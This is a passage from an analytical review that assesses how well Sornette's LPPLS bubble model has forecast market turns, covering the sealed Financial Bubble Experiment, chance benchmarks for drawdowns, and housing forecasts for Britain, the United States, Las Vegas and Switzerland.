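Jiang and colleagues are right that the 2002 forecast should not count as a false alarm in that record, because it did not give an end date for a bubble. The difference between the formulas is also real, and the group had described it before the forecast failed. Jiang and colleagues also mention the better fits in pounds and euros, but explicitly do not claim that these make the failed forecast a success.

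The failure still counts against the theory. Both kinds of forecast use nearly the same formula, test for oscillations in the same way and rely on the same explanation, imitation among investors. *The US 2000-2003 Market Descent* called its predictions an important further step in testing the hypothesis behind the LPPLS model. Since a success would have supported the hypothesis, the failure must weaken it. The comparison with a birth also assumes the point in dispute, because doctors know from millions of births how long a pregnancy lasts, and nobody has comparable evidence about bubbles.

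The episode also shows that a fit may look statistically significant and still predict badly. In 2002 Sornette and Zhou reported that adding a second, faster wave to the formula improved the fit at a confidence level above 99.8 per cent. They later used the same type of test to compare the basic formula with the more flexible one, and found a probability of about 8 in a trillion that the result was due to chance. They distrusted that figure because the test assumes that each day's error is independent. When they allowed errors to persist for up to a month, the probability rose to 11 per cent. Researchers face the same problem of dependent errors when they fit formulas to bubbles.

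### How a record can improve after the event

A forecaster who publishes an inner and an outer window for the peak can decide afterwards which one to emphasise. Suppose that by luck alone the peak would fall in the inner window 10 per cent of the time and in the outer one 30 per cent. If she reports whichever window succeeds, she will be right 30 per cent of the time, and in a third of those cases she will also seem very precise. She can avoid the problem by stating in advance which window counts.

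An analyst can also choose the index. The three Chinese indices peaked on different dates within 18 days in 2007. Measuring each in eight units, as Zhou and Sornette did with the S&P 500, would produce 24 price series, and the best fit among 24 will usually look good.

A broad definition of success, such as one that includes slower growth, has an even larger effect. Suppose monthly growth rates are random and independent. When a month has the fastest growth of the past 12, the next month will be slower 12 times out of 13, because each of the 13 months is equally likely to be the fastest. Someone who predicted slower growth after every such month would be right 92 per cent of the time without any model. A forecast of a fall of at least 20 per cent within three months would be much harder to get right by luck.

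Leaving out failures can make even useless forecasts look good. If each forecast has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding by luck, someone who makes ten independent forecasts has an 89 per cent chance of at least one success. Jiang and colleagues list successful forecasts for house prices in Britain and the United States, for oil and for Chinese shares. To judge that list, a reader needs to know how many other forecasts the group made. In *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2009), Sornette, Woodard and colleagues addressed this problem by committing to forecasts in advance and then reporting how each one turned out.

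### When a miss becomes an exogenous crash

A model's defenders can also remove a miss from the record by blaming the crash on outside news. Shu and Zhu state that the LPPLS model suits only endogenous crashes, which arise from within the market. By the group's own count, these account for only about half of exceptionally large drawdowns, so even a model that predicted them all would miss the rest. Investors lose money in both kinds and cannot know which will come next.

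The crash of 2020 shows how the classification can protect the model. American shares lost about a third of their value in five weeks as COVID-19 spread, and most people would call that crash exogenous. But the 2021 study discussed earlier finds the LPPLS pattern in prices before the fall and classifies the crash as endogenous, the result of instability that had built up in the market itself.

If that is correct, the crash counts as a success for the model, although the researchers found the pattern only afterwards. If they had found no pattern, the model's defenders could have attributed the crash to the pandemic and excluded it as exogenous, so it would not have counted as a miss either way.

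Misses can be identified only if someone classifies crashes without looking at the fits, for example by whether major unexpected news came first. Under that rule, the 2020 crash would be exogenous, and the pattern before it would be either a coincidence or a sign that the market was already fragile.

Other cases would be harder to classify. Jiang and colleagues argue that the Shanghai market's turn in 2009 had no visible outside cause, citing bank lending that was still growing by about 35 per cent a year. Yet they also cite a news report of 30 July, the day after the first sharp fall, in which the investor Kenneth Fisher dismissed speculation that the government would limit bank loans. Investors were evidently discussing a possible outside cause at the time.

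A scorer can avoid such disputes by counting every crash above a fixed size, whatever caused it, as Brée, Challet and Peirano did for the S&P 500.

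## How forecasts sealed in advance compare with chance

Sornette's group accepted that backtests could not settle whether its method worked. In November 2009 it started the Financial Bubble Experiment, committing to make forecasts before the outcome was known and to assess them publicly about six months later. The experiment tested two hypotheses: that researchers can diagnose a bubble before it ends (H1), and that they can bracket the date of its end more reliably than chance (H2). Sornette and colleagues compare H1 to diagnosing cancer and H2 to forecasting how long the patient has left.

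### How to seal a forecast

The group worried about liability, ethics and speculation, so it did not want to publish its forecasts at once. It wrote each forecast in a file, kept the file private and published its digital fingerprint, a string of letters and numbers that a standard algorithm computes from the file. Changing a single comma in the file changes the string, and nobody can work out the text from the string. Once the group released the file, anyone could recompute the fingerprint and check that it matched the published one.

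The group posted the fingerprints on a public preprint server, which dates every upload and keeps earlier versions. It first used the MD5 algorithm, but a skilled person can construct two different files with the same MD5 fingerprint and could later reveal whichever turned out to be right. Four days after the launch, the group added fingerprints from a stronger family of algorithms.

Sornette and colleagues also promised to reveal every forecast, successful or not, and said they were not running a similar experiment anywhere else. This dealt with the problem of forgotten failures better than anything the group had done before.

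They fixed the assets and dates in advance but did not say what event would count as a success. They acknowledged that a precise definition would have been desirable, listed some possible scoring methods and left the choice for later.

### Four assets in the first round

The group sealed three forecasts on 2 November 2009 and a fourth on 23 December, and revealed them all on 3 May 2010. Each had an inner window, from the 20th to the 80th percentile of the fitted end dates, and an outer one, from the 5th to the 95th. The group said the windows implied probabilities of 60 and 90 per cent respectively.

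| Asset | Inner window | Outer window | Largest drawdown after the forecast | The group's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian shares (Ibovespa index) | 27 Oct–29 Nov 2009 | 19 Oct–17 Dec 2009 | 11% in 30 days | Success |
| Merrill Lynch index of euro-area corporate bonds | 27 Oct 2009–16 Jan 2010 | 11 Oct 2009–9 Feb 2010 | 0.7% in 13 days | Change came before the forecast |
| Gold | 5 Nov 2009–25 Feb 2010 | 13 Oct 2009–7 Sept 2010 | 13% in 68 days | Success |
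| Cotton futures | 31 Dec 2009–16 March 2010 | 5 Dec 2009–9 April 2010 | 12% in 32 days | Ambiguous |

Brazilian shares began to fall about two weeks after the outer window closed. The group counted the forecast as a success because the index had levelled off within the window. As evidence, it cited the proportion of days on which the index rose. Measured over 90 days, this reached 65 per cent in the middle of the outer window and then fell back to about half. Gold showed almost the same pattern.

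Such a drop is weak evidence, because chance would also produce it. If an asset rises on half of all days, the proportion of rising days in a 90-day period varies with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. Anyone who scans thousands of assets will find some that rose on 65 per cent of the past 90 days, and most of those will rise on about half of the next 90. The group picked its assets after long runs of gains, so it should have expected gains to become less frequent.

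Gold did begin to fall inside the inner window. But that window covered 62 per cent of the days between the last price used and the end of the evaluation, and the outer window covered all of them and extended four months beyond. Gold's new regime was also brief by the group's own judgement. On 12 May 2010, nine days after announcing that the gold bubble had ended, the group listed gold as a bubble again, this time priced in Swiss francs.

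The bond index never fell by as much as 1 per cent, but its growth slowed from 20 to 9.1 per cent a year one to two months before the forecast. The group said a newer measure would have led it to reject this asset. Only 11 of the 619 time windows tested showed the LPPLS pattern, compared with 69 of 212 for Brazil, although many of the bond windows covered years before the boom.

Cotton fell in the middle of its inner window, but it had fallen by similar amounts during the previous year, and it soon recovered. The group called this a partial success or failure and suggested that it had found a "baby" bubble inside a larger one. That diagnosis was good, since cotton rose from about 75 cents a pound in December 2009 to more than $2 in March 2011, and anyone who had sold in the forecast window would have missed most of the boom.

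The university's press account of the results from Sornette and colleagues is more positive. It says all four assets showed a clear change of regime, in line with the theory, and then describes the doubts about cotton.

### How often a price falls by 10 per cent anyway

Three of the four assets fell by 11 to 13 per cent within about six months. Whether that is impressive depends on how often such falls happen without a bubble. The group did not publish a benchmark, so the following calculation is not theirs.

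Take an asset whose log price moves at random, with no upward or downward trend. Its current drawdown is zero whenever the price sets a new high and grows as the price falls from there. The probability that the drawdown never reaches a fraction d in a period of T years is approximately

(4/π) exp(−π² σ² T / 8h²)

where σ is the yearly volatility and h = −ln(1 − d). The approximation is good when the answer is not close to 1. For a drawdown of 10 per cent, h is 0.105. With a volatility of 20 per cent and half a year, σ²T is 0.02, and the formula gives 0.14. The asset therefore has an 86 per cent chance of falling by at least 10 per cent from some peak within six months.

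This figure assumes someone is watching every price. Daily closing prices miss some of the highs and lows, which reduces the chance to about 77 per cent. The table gives both versions, using the full series where the short formula is inaccurate.

| Yearly volatility | Fall of 10% or more, all prices | Fall of 10% or more, closing prices | Fall of 20% or more, all prices | Fall of 20% or more, closing prices |
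|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 22% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 86% | 77% | 23% | 19% |
| 30% | 99% | 96% | 58% | 49% |

Actual asset prices tend to drift upward, which makes falls somewhat rarer, and their volatility changes. But the main result still holds, that a fall of 10 per cent within half a year is ordinary for a share index or a commodity. Three independent assets with a volatility of 20 per cent would all have such a fall about 46 per cent of the time, judged by closing prices.

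The drawdowns in the first round are therefore evidence for H2 only if they happened when forecast. Brazil's inner window was the most demanding, covering only 17 per cent of the evaluation period, and the fall in Brazil missed it. The falls in gold and cotton came within their inner windows, but each of those windows covered about 60 per cent of the period.

### Seven assets in the second round

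In the next round, Sornette and colleagues named seven assets. They diagnosed bubbles in cotton, gold and oil, all priced in Swiss francs, but gave no dates. They gave date windows for the other four, and the table compares those windows with how prices moved in 2010.

| Asset | Inner window | Outer window | Price in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palladium, in Swiss francs | 5 June–5 July | 16 May–22 July | Fell steeply in the week of 17 May |
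| Platinum, in Swiss francs | 2 June–4 Aug | 23 May–16 Sept | Fell steeply in the week of 17 May |
| Nasdaq Composite index | 5 July–12 Aug | 28 May–19 Aug | Peaked on 23 April, lowest close on 2 July |
| American property shares (FTSE EPRA) | 18 May–16 July | 13 May–22 Aug | Fell from spring highs until early July |

The Nasdaq forecast was late. The index had peaked 19 days before the analysis, which was dated 12 May, and by 2 July it had lost 17 per cent. The inner window opened three days later, when the recovery was beginning. By 1 November, when the group revealed the forecasts, the index was only 1 per cent below its April high. The two metals fell sharply before their inner windows opened, though palladium's fall was just inside its outer window. The property forecast did best, since much of the decline happened inside its window, but those shares also recovered.

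The seal was also weaker than in the first round. The analysis is dated 12 May, but the preprint server didn't receive the fingerprint until 31 May. By then all four outer windows and the inner window for property shares had opened, and share prices had fallen a long way during May. The independent date stamp was meant to rule out changes to the file, but it can't do so for those 19 days. Nothing suggests that the group made any.

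### Twenty-seven assets in the third round

The last of the three rounds was much larger. On 12 November 2010, the group sealed a list of 27 bubbles, with windows for 25 of them, based on prices up to 10 November. The median inner window was four weeks long, and the one for cotton lasted only from 12 to 13 November.

When the group revealed the list in May 2011, it graded each forecast −1, 0 or 1, and called the grades "somewhat subjective". For H1, 24 of the 27 assets received a 1 and three received a 0. A count of the grades for H2, the forecast of the end date, gives this result:

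| Grade for H2 | Number of forecasts | Assets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 15 | Nine share and commodity indices, an exchange-traded fund of Singapore shares, Freeport McMoRan, F5 Networks, corn, cotton, the Australian dollar |
| 0 | 5 | The Jakarta and Korean share indices, Intuit, palladium, silver |
| −1 (worst) | 3 | The Taiwanese share index, Starbucks, United Rentals |
| No grade | 2 | Copper, sugar |

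Fifteen successes out of 23 graded forecasts is weaker evidence of skill than it appears. If a useless method had an even chance of success on each forecast, and the forecasts were independent, it would do at least this well about 11 per cent of the time. Nobody knows a useless method's true chance of success, because the group chose the grades after seeing the prices.

A forecast could also get a high grade without a lasting fall in price. Cotton lost about a quarter of its price in the two weeks from 10 November, then rose to a new record within months. The Nasdaq-100 index dipped by a few per cent in mid-November, but when the group graded its forecast for the index as a success, the index was roughly 10 per cent above its level at the start of November.

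### Why 25 forecasts were not 25 tests

Many of the forecasts on the list amounted to the same prediction. Three of the indices covered American technology shares and two covered baskets of commodities, while copper, corn, cotton, silver and sugar also appeared separately. According to Sornette and colleagues, at least 20 of the 25 assets had a major correction within three days of 10 November. At least 13 of the 15 forecasts that earned a 1 were for these assets. Four assets had no such correction, and only one of their forecasts earned a 1.

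Twenty-four of the 25 outer windows included 15 November, so a single worldwide fall in the middle of the month could make nearly all the forecasts look right, while a continued rise would have made nearly all of them look wrong.

Statisticians express this as an effective number of tests. If n forecasts succeed or fail with an average correlation of ρ between each pair, they carry about as much information as

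n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 25 forecasts, a correlation of 0.1 leaves about seven, 0.3 leaves three and 0.5 leaves two. With so many assets falling in the same few days, two or three is a more realistic figure than 25.

It is fairer to treat the round as one forecast, that markets around the world were about to turn, and that forecast was good. If broad corrections start three times a year, a four-week window has about a 20 per cent chance of including the start of one by luck. But 21 of the 25 outer windows opened before the last price in the data, and some of the corrections may have begun before the group sealed the list, so the round is at best one mild success.

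### What a stricter test would require

A stricter test would define the event before sealing the forecast, for example as a fall of a stated size that begins within a single specified period. The size should depend on the asset's volatility, since a 10 per cent fall is routine for a technology share but unusual for a bond index.

The test would also need a comparison group. For each asset with an LPPLS pattern, the researchers could seal the name of a second asset that had risen as much and was as volatile but lacked the pattern, and use the same forecast window for both. If the two groups fell equally often, the pattern would have added nothing to the forecasts. The comparison would also account for worldwide corrections, since they would affect both groups.

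Someone outside the group should score the forecasts and check the stated probabilities. If these are accurate, about 60 per cent of bubbles should end inside their inner windows and 90 per cent inside their outer ones. If luck alone would put the end inside the window 30 per cent of the time, only 17 independent forecasts would be needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a method that was right 60 per cent of the time, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The Experiment produced 33 dated forecasts, but the group made them on only four occasions.

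The group accepted small corrections as successes because crashes like those of 1987 and 2008 happen only once or twice a decade, and waiting for enough of them would take longer than an academic career. The difficulty is real, but a test on small corrections does not show whether the method can predict large crashes.

### Missed events against time under alarm

A method that raises alarms without naming an end date needs a different kind of score. Such a method could catch every crash by warning all the time, or avoid false alarms by never warning. An error diagram shows how well a method does between these extremes by plotting the fraction of events missed against the fraction of time spent under alarm.

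On a plot of the fraction of events missed against the fraction of time under alarm, permanent alarm is the point (1, 0) and permanent silence is (0, 1). Random alarms fall, on average, on the straight line between them, because alarms that cover 20 per cent of the time catch about 20 per cent of events. A perfect method would be close to (0, 0). Most methods have an adjustable threshold, and lowering it increases the time under alarm and reduces misses, which traces a curve on the plot. A method is better the further its curve lies below the straight line.

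Suppose a method spends 20 per cent of the time under alarm and catches six of ten crashes. Random alarms covering the same share of time would have less than a 1 per cent chance of doing as well. If the method caught two of only three crashes, it would miss a slightly smaller fraction, but random alarms would have a 10 per cent chance of matching it. A point on the diagram is therefore hard to interpret without the number of crashes.

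The diagram also shows why counting hits is not enough to judge skill. The conditions that Graf von Bothmer and Meister applied to the Dow gave a warning in 65 of the 229 windows that preceded a crash, so they missed 72 per cent. Random alarms covering 28 per cent of the time would miss about as many. Whether the conditions had any skill depends on how often they also gave a warning when no crash followed.

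### The rebound study

The main evidence in the backtest of S&P 500 rebounds described earlier comes from error diagrams. *Diagnosis and Prediction of Market Rebounds in Financial Markets* (Yan, Woodard and Sornette, 2010) describes the backtest more fully. About 22 per cent of the fits in the paper had the shape of a negative bubble.

They used a technique from earthquake prediction rather than simply trusting the t_c of each fit. They split the pre-1975 fits by whether their t_c was close to a real rebound, then looked for combinations of parameter values that were common in the fits close to a rebound and rare in the others. For each later day, they collected the fits whose t_c was nearby, calculated what share of the distinguishing combinations belonged to the rebound type, and raised an alarm if the share was high.

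Yan and colleagues report that the curves for the years after 1975 fell well below the line for random alarms. Yan, Rebib and colleagues (2011) ran another backtest in *Detection of Crashes and Rebounds in Major Equity Markets*. They extended the method to crashes and to ten share indices, and found that it beat chance for most of them.

Random alarms are too weak a benchmark here because of how the studies define the events. Every rebound in the S&P 500 study is by definition the lowest price in at least 200 days, so an alarm raised at every 200-day closing low would never miss one. In a random walk without a trend, such lows occur on only about 4 per cent of days. This rule would be almost perfect on the error diagram but useless in practice, since most such lows are followed by lower ones.

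An LPPLS fit to an accelerating fall will often raise an alarm near a 200-day low for the same reason. To show that the model adds something, its alarms would have to beat this simple rule, not just random alarms. The same is true of the crashes in the 2011 study, which defines a crash as the highest price in the 100 days on either side, without requiring any particular fall afterwards. A market that reached a high and then drifted 3 per cent lower over the next 100 days would count as a crash.

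### Tests of the confidence indicator

Later work relies mostly on the LPPLS confidence indicator, the fraction of time windows in which the fit passes the filters. *Detection of Chinese Stock Market Bubbles with LPPLS Confidence Indicator* describes it as one of the key indicators of the Financial Crisis Observatory, which Sornette's group set up at ETH Zurich in 2008. Under the paper's strict filters, the fitted curve must imply a crash risk that is never negative and stay within 15 per cent of the actual price.

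The published tests are backtests. The Chinese study examines earlier bubbles, as does *Real-time Prediction of Bitcoin Bubble Crashes*, despite its title. *The 2020 Global Stock Market Crash* (2021) applied the indicator to a crash that had happened almost a year earlier. Each day's value of the indicator uses only earlier prices, but the researchers chose the filters, window lengths and markets when they already knew the outcome.

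In *Forecasting Financial Crashes*, Sornette, Gerlach and Zhao (2020) applied LPPLS indicators to 15 years of share index data from five countries. This is a better design than a study of one famous crash because it includes long periods without a crash, when false alarms can show up, but it is still a backtest. They also say that the Observatory's monthly reports gave advance warning of many of the events, but they were judging their own group's reports.

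Under the model's theory, estimates of the critical time, t_c, should become more accurate as that time approaches. *Verification and Validation of Log-Periodic Power Law Models* (2021) tested this independently and found that the average error fell as the data approached t_c, but not by a statistically significant amount. The critical points in that test were far more extreme than real crashes, so the result may not carry over to markets.

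### The Observatory since 2011

The Observatory grew after the Experiment. By 2014, according to Sornette and Cauwels, it was using a supercomputer to check 25,000 price series every day. A scan of that size needs a very low false-alarm rate. If one series in a hundred matched the pattern by chance, the scan would produce about 250 false alarms a day.

In the same year, *Physics and Financial Economics (1776-2014)* repeated that only advance forecasts can avoid the biases of backtests. But the Observatory's regular reports came to emphasise how many assets were in a bubble, which is closer to H1 than to H2. Financial Sense's *A Supercomputer Is Betting on a Market Crash in the Months Ahead* (2017) describes the July 2017 report, which found that more than 36 per cent of stocks were in a positive bubble, up from 32 per cent a month earlier. The Observatory also tracked four model portfolios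 in the report, and expected those that followed the trend to do well at first and those that bet against it to do better over longer periods.

The website inferred the crash in the article's title, and the passages it quotes from the report contain no date or size. The S&P 500 rose about 18 per cent between the end of June 2017 and late January 2018. It then fell 10 per cent in two weeks but remained above its level at the time of the report. A reader could call the report early, wrong or vindicated, because it gave no length for the "longer time scales".

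The Observatory's clearest claim to a public warning in this period is about China in 2015. Sornette and others later documented that the Observatory had flagged the bubble on its website in real time and included it in its report for June 2015. This supports H1 in one prominent case, but as with the Experiment, the people who made the diagnosis also assessed it.

According to an undated profile of Sornette by the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, the Observatory provides a daily survey of more than 25,000 assets and a summary of the main bubbles. The latest firmly dated account of its monthly reports is from December 2020, and it is unclear whether they still appear in 2026. CXO Advisory logged some of Sornette's earlier market forecasts, but no outsider appears to have published a complete score of the Experiment's three rounds or of the monthly reports.

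## Housing: the forecasts for Britain, the United States and Switzerland

House prices can take years to fall after buyers leave the market, whereas share prices can fall within minutes. Many homeowners refuse to sell for less than their neighbours got last year, so the number of sales collapses first. In *Is There A Real Estate Bubble in Switzerland?*, Ardila, Cauwels and colleagues (2013) therefore expect housing bubbles to end in stagnation or slow decline more often than in a crash. They are probably right, but this makes their forecasts harder to test, because a forecast counts as a success even if prices only stop rising.

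### Slow sales and smoothed indices

Most houses sell only once in several years, so nobody can record their prices daily, as exchanges do for shares. The American Case-Shiller indices combine many pairs of successive sales of the same house. Each monthly figure uses sales from that month and the two before it (Zhou and Sornette, 2007, *Analysis of the real estate market in Las Vegas*).

Suppose that true prices over six months are 100, 101, 102, 103, 102 and 101. They peak in the fourth month, but the three-month average peaks in the fifth. The figures come out about two months late, and a single lower reading may be noise, so prices may have been falling for half a year before anyone can be sure that they are.

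Infrequent data also hide the oscillations that the LPPLS model uses to estimate the critical time, t_c. If each wave is about a third as long as the one before, as in the British fits below, a peak four years before t_c is followed by others about 16 months, five and a half months and two months before t_c. A quarterly index cannot show the last of these clearly.

Forecasters also have few past cycles to learn from. Sornette and Cauwels count only three corrections in inflation-adjusted American house prices from 1974 to 2014, which began in 1979, 1989 and 2006.

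### Britain slowed in 2004 and fell after 2007

In early 2003, British house prices were rising by more than 20 per cent a year. In *2000-2003 Real Estate Bubble in the UK but not in the USA*, Zhou and Sornette concluded that this was an unsustainable bubble. They fitted three curves to six versions of the Halifax index, a monthly measure published by a large mortgage lender. The versions covered overlapping groups of sales, such as all houses, new houses and first-time buyers, so they were not independent tests.

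| Curve | Estimates of t_c across the six indices | Exponent m |
|---|---|---|
| LPPLS, fitted to the log price | 28 Nov–27 Dec 2003 | 0.01 |
| LPPLS with a second, faster wave | 25 Nov 2003–20 Jan 2004 | 0.01 to 0.07 |
| LPPLS curve fitted to the price itself | 21 Feb–13 Aug 2004 | −0.59 to −0.34 |

The paper's abstract and conclusion give only one date for a crash or change of direction, around the end of 2003. Zhou and Sornette preferred the fits to the log price because they gave less scattered estimates. The fits to the price itself also had negative exponents, which would make the price infinite at t_c.

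The fits they preferred are hardly more realistic. For all houses, the fitted log price at t_c is 35.89, which is finite but corresponds to an index of about 4 quadrillion, compared with a real index of around 450. None of the 18 exponents in the paper is between 0.1 and 0.9, the range Sornette's group later used to filter fits.

The paper also contains a sign that the date might be too early. When Zhou and Sornette extended the data month by month, the basic LPPLS fit gave later and later values of t_c for all six indices. They took this to mean that the true end lay beyond the range in which the formula could give a reliable date. They relied on the version with a second wave, which gave steadier estimates for five of the six.

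Prices rose by well over 10 per cent in the first half of 2004. Growth then slowed sharply, from around 20 per cent a year in the summer of 2004 to a few per cent a year later. In June 2005, Zhou and Sornette, in *Is There a Real-Estate Bubble in the US?*, wrote that the market had turned in mid-2004, as their second set of dates had predicted, and that the first set had been half a year early. They now gave equal prominence to dates from the fits they had rated worse. (They say they made both predictions in February 2003, but the tables they cite use prices up to April. Either way, the dates preceded the outcome.)

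The mid-2004 date was a good forecast of the slowdown in British house prices, but not of the end of the boom. Prices soon picked up again and peaked in the second half of 2007, more than a fifth above their mid-2004 level. By the spring of 2009 they had fallen by about a fifth, back to roughly that level.

In 2009, Sornette and Woodard still dated the British peak to mid-2004, although their paper cites the argument that falling house prices in America and Britain helped cause the financial crisis. The warning was more than three years early as a forecast of a crash, and it succeeded as a forecast of a change of regime only if a slowdown of about a year lasted long enough to count as one.

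### No American bubble in 2003, and then 22

The 2003 paper found "no evidence whatsoever" of a bubble in the United States. After inflation, new house prices had grown at a steady 2.3 per cent a year nationally, and at 1.6 to 3.5 per cent in the four main regions. Zhou and Sornette therefore agreed with Greenspan, who had attributed the rise to low mortgage rates, immigration and a shortage of land.

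Their willingness to reject a bubble deserves some credit, because a method that finds one everywhere is useless. It also shows how quickly such a result can go out of date. Two years later they looked at price indices for the 50 states and the District of Columbia and sorted them into three groups:

- 21 had grown at a roughly constant rate, averaging 4.6 per cent a year.
- 8 had recently begun to accelerate.
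- 22 showed clear faster-than-exponential growth, mostly in the Northeast and West.

They sorted by eye because they thought the differences too obvious to need a formal test. Few people would now dispute the extreme cases, but another analyst could have drawn the boundaries elsewhere, and nobody can calculate how often this procedure would raise a false alarm.

At the time, many economists judged house prices by comparing the cost of owning with the cost of renting. A simple version of the calculation is

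annual cost of owning = price × (interest + taxes and upkeep − expected price growth)

Zhou and Sornette criticised a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York for circular reasoning. They argued that it had found little overvaluation in 2005 because it assumed that prices would keep rising. Such an assumption can greatly raise the estimated value of a house. Suppose a house would rent for 12,000 dollars a year, interest is 5 per cent, and taxes and upkeep come to 3 per cent. The house is worth 200,000 dollars if buyers expect prices to grow by 2 per cent a year, and 400,000 if they expect 5 per cent.

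### A date from the wrong market

Zhou and Sornette could learn much less from house prices about when the bubble would end. They fitted a smooth power law, without oscillations, to new-house prices. The estimated t_c was early 2005 for three of the four regions, at about the last data point, but spring 2008 for the West. The national estimate was the start of 2006. When they used the average of the 22 accelerating series, t_c again tended to fall close to the latest price for some start dates. They concluded that the simple fit was "not very reliable" for dating the end.

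To estimate the date, they used the S&P 500 Home Index, which had a value for every trading day. They fitted LPPLS curves to data up to the spring of 2005, with many different start dates, and the estimates of t_c settled around mid-2006. A more flexible version gave a wider spread around the same date. From these fits, they forecast that the housing bubble would probably turn in about mid-2006.

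The paper does not describe the index, but a daily index of S&P 500 members can only be an index of share prices. It is almost certainly the index of homebuilders, which then included Centex, KB Home and Pulte. The fits support this reading, because Zhou and Sornette wrote that the bubble in the Home Index had started after 1993, yet they had found no bubble in American house prices up to the end of 2002.

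Homebuilders' shares peaked in the summer of 2005, a few months after the last price in the fit and about a year before the estimated t_c. By mid-2006 they had lost well over a third of their value. The LPPLS theory allows a crash before t_c, so the early peak doesn't refute the theory, but an investor who waited until mid-2006 to sell would have been through most of the early decline.

House prices did peak close to the forecast date on some measures:

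| Measure | Peak |
|---|---|
| Homebuilders' shares | Summer 2005 |
| Case-Shiller national index, in the quarterly version of the time | Second quarter of 2006 |
| Case-Shiller index of 10 cities | June 2006 |
| Case-Shiller index of 20 cities | July 2006 |
| National purchase index of the federal housing regulator | Spring 2007 |

The regulator's index peaked later partly because it covered only houses with mortgages that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac had bought or guaranteed. It therefore largely left out the riskiest loans and the most expensive houses. Adjusted for inflation, prices peaked earlier, and Sornette and Cauwels place that peak in early 2006.

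Dumé (2005), in *US bubble set to burst*, reported the forecast on 7 June 2005, a year ahead, and explained that prices might either fall or level off. If the peak had been equally likely in any month of the following five years, a six-month window centred on mid-2006 would have had a 10 per cent chance of including it, which makes this a respectable result for a single forecast.

The match is weak evidence for the LPPLS model, however, because the date came from homebuilders' shares and the peak was in house prices. The paper gives no reason why the two should reach their critical times together. Share prices reflect expected profits, so they would normally turn before house prices, as they did. If mid-2006 had been the right date for the shares, house prices should have peaked later still. The paper was right that house prices were accelerating, but a good deal of its success with the date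 was luck.

### Las Vegas returns to "normal"

In the 2007 paper on Las Vegas, Zhou and Sornette reported that price growth had slowed or stopped during 2006 in most of the 22 areas, and that prices in most of the 20 Case-Shiller cities had peaked in mid-2006. They regarded this as confirmation of their forecast.

Their data ended too soon to settle the question. American house prices usually rise faster in spring and summer, so in a slowing market an index without seasonal adjustment often reaches a high in late summer, even if it sets a new record the next year. Prices in Seattle, where the latest value in the data was the highest, kept rising until the summer of 2007.

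The rest of the paper examines 27 postal areas of Las Vegas up to March 2005. It contains a direct estimate of the feedback that the theory requires. Across all areas and months, growth was higher when prices were higher:

g = 0.00922 × (p/100) − 0.00747

Here p is the index and g its monthly growth rate. Growth is about 0.2 per cent a month when the index is 100, and 1.1 per cent when it is 200. If this relation continued, the price would reach infinity at a finite date. But when Zhou and Sornette left out the twelve months from October 2003, growth no longer depended on the price. The evidence for feedback therefore comes from a single year, in which prices in all 27 areas rose together.

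They concluded that Las Vegas had been in a bubble from about 2003 to mid-2004 and had then returned smoothly to normal growth, two years before the rest of the country. Curves fitted to longer periods put t_c in 2007 or 2008, which they dismissed as unreliable.

As a check, they used the usual seasonal pattern to predict whether price growth would speed up or slow down each month. From April 2005 to September 2006, the predictions were right for all 27 areas in every month except one, when they were wrong for six areas. They took this as further evidence that the market had returned to a normal phase without a bubble. But the seasonal pattern can persist in a falling market, because it describes changes in growth, not whether prices rise or fall.

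Las Vegas prices peaked in 2006 and then fell by about 60 per cent, one of the worst collapses in any American city. This collapse is the most damaging result in the group's housing record. The group's definition of a bubble depends on accelerating growth, so the bubble counted as over once growth slowed, even though prices were still far above what local buyers could sustain. An investor who took the return to normal growth as a sign that it was safe to buy would have bought near the top.

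### Eleven Swiss districts

The next set of housing forecasts was larger and better documented. Ardila, Cauwels and colleagues studied asking prices in all 166 Swiss districts from 2005 to 2012, using about a million advertisements from comparis.ch. Early in 2013 they named 11 "critical" districts and gave a range of dates for the end of each bubble. They named seven more where they thought the bubble had already burst.

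All 11 windows began in the first quarter of 2013, immediately after the data ended. Two closed at the end of that year, eight in the first quarter of 2014 and one in the second. The researchers had discarded any fit that put t_c in the third quarter of 2014 or later, which left only six possible quarters, and every window covered at least four of them. A bubble that ended within those six quarters was therefore very likely to end inside its window, and none of the remaining fits could predict a later end.

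The bank UBS published a rival list based on measures such as rents, incomes and mortgage debt. It included Geneva and Zurich, but Ardila and colleagues found no bubbles there because prices had risen in nearly a straight line. In the canton of Geneva, the asking price of apartments had risen by an average of 156 francs per square metre each quarter.

Ardila and colleagues predicted a soft landing for Switzerland as a whole because there had been no construction boom, the central bank had ordered banks to hold more capital against mortgages, and borrowers now had to put down more of their own money. This forecast was right, but it came from their reading of the economy, not from the fitted curves.

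In the doctoral thesis *Dynamic Approaches to Real Estate Bubbles*, Ardila Alvarez (2016) followed the districts until mid-2016. The group had published updates roughly every six months, so the forecasts were made in advance. By then, no district was still critical and the market had visibly cooled. Of the 12 districts that had ever been critical, Ardila Alvarez counted 10 as successes.

That score is too generous. A forecast counted as a success if the district moved to "regime change" or "to monitor" within a year and a half, and "to monitor" included districts where prices were still rising but the model no longer found a bubble. The thesis records a confirmed change of regime in only three of the 12 districts by mid-2014, and in six by mid-2016.

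The forecast window for Horgen, on Lake Zurich, ran to mid-2014, and the district had been in the "to monitor" category since mid-2013. Yet asking prices for apartments there rose by 10 per cent in the year to mid-2016. By then they were 76 per cent above their level in early 2007, the largest increase in the thesis's ranking of districts.

Ardila Alvarez acknowledges some of these problems, calling the limit of a year and a half "rather ad-hoc" and saying that the researchers used subjective judgement to decide which signals were strong. Another problem is that new lending rules slowed the whole market at about the same time, and the thesis has no comparison group of districts where prices had risen as much without accelerating.

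Asking prices add further uncertainty because they can differ from sale prices. Nationally, asking prices grew by 1 per cent a quarter and sale prices by 0.93 per cent. At district level, the averages were 0.76 per cent for asking prices and 1.25 per cent for sale prices, equivalent to gains of 9.5 and 16 per cent over three years. The thesis finds strong statistical evidence that the two move together over the long run, but it could test only the 32 districts with enough sales. From 2013, sale prices were on average higher than asking prices, so asking prices may have exaggerated the slowdown.

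Swiss prices did not crash after 2016 either. They grew slowly for a few years and then rose quickly during the pandemic. The forecasts identified a slowdown in part of the market, but not a lasting peak.

### Many cities and few booms

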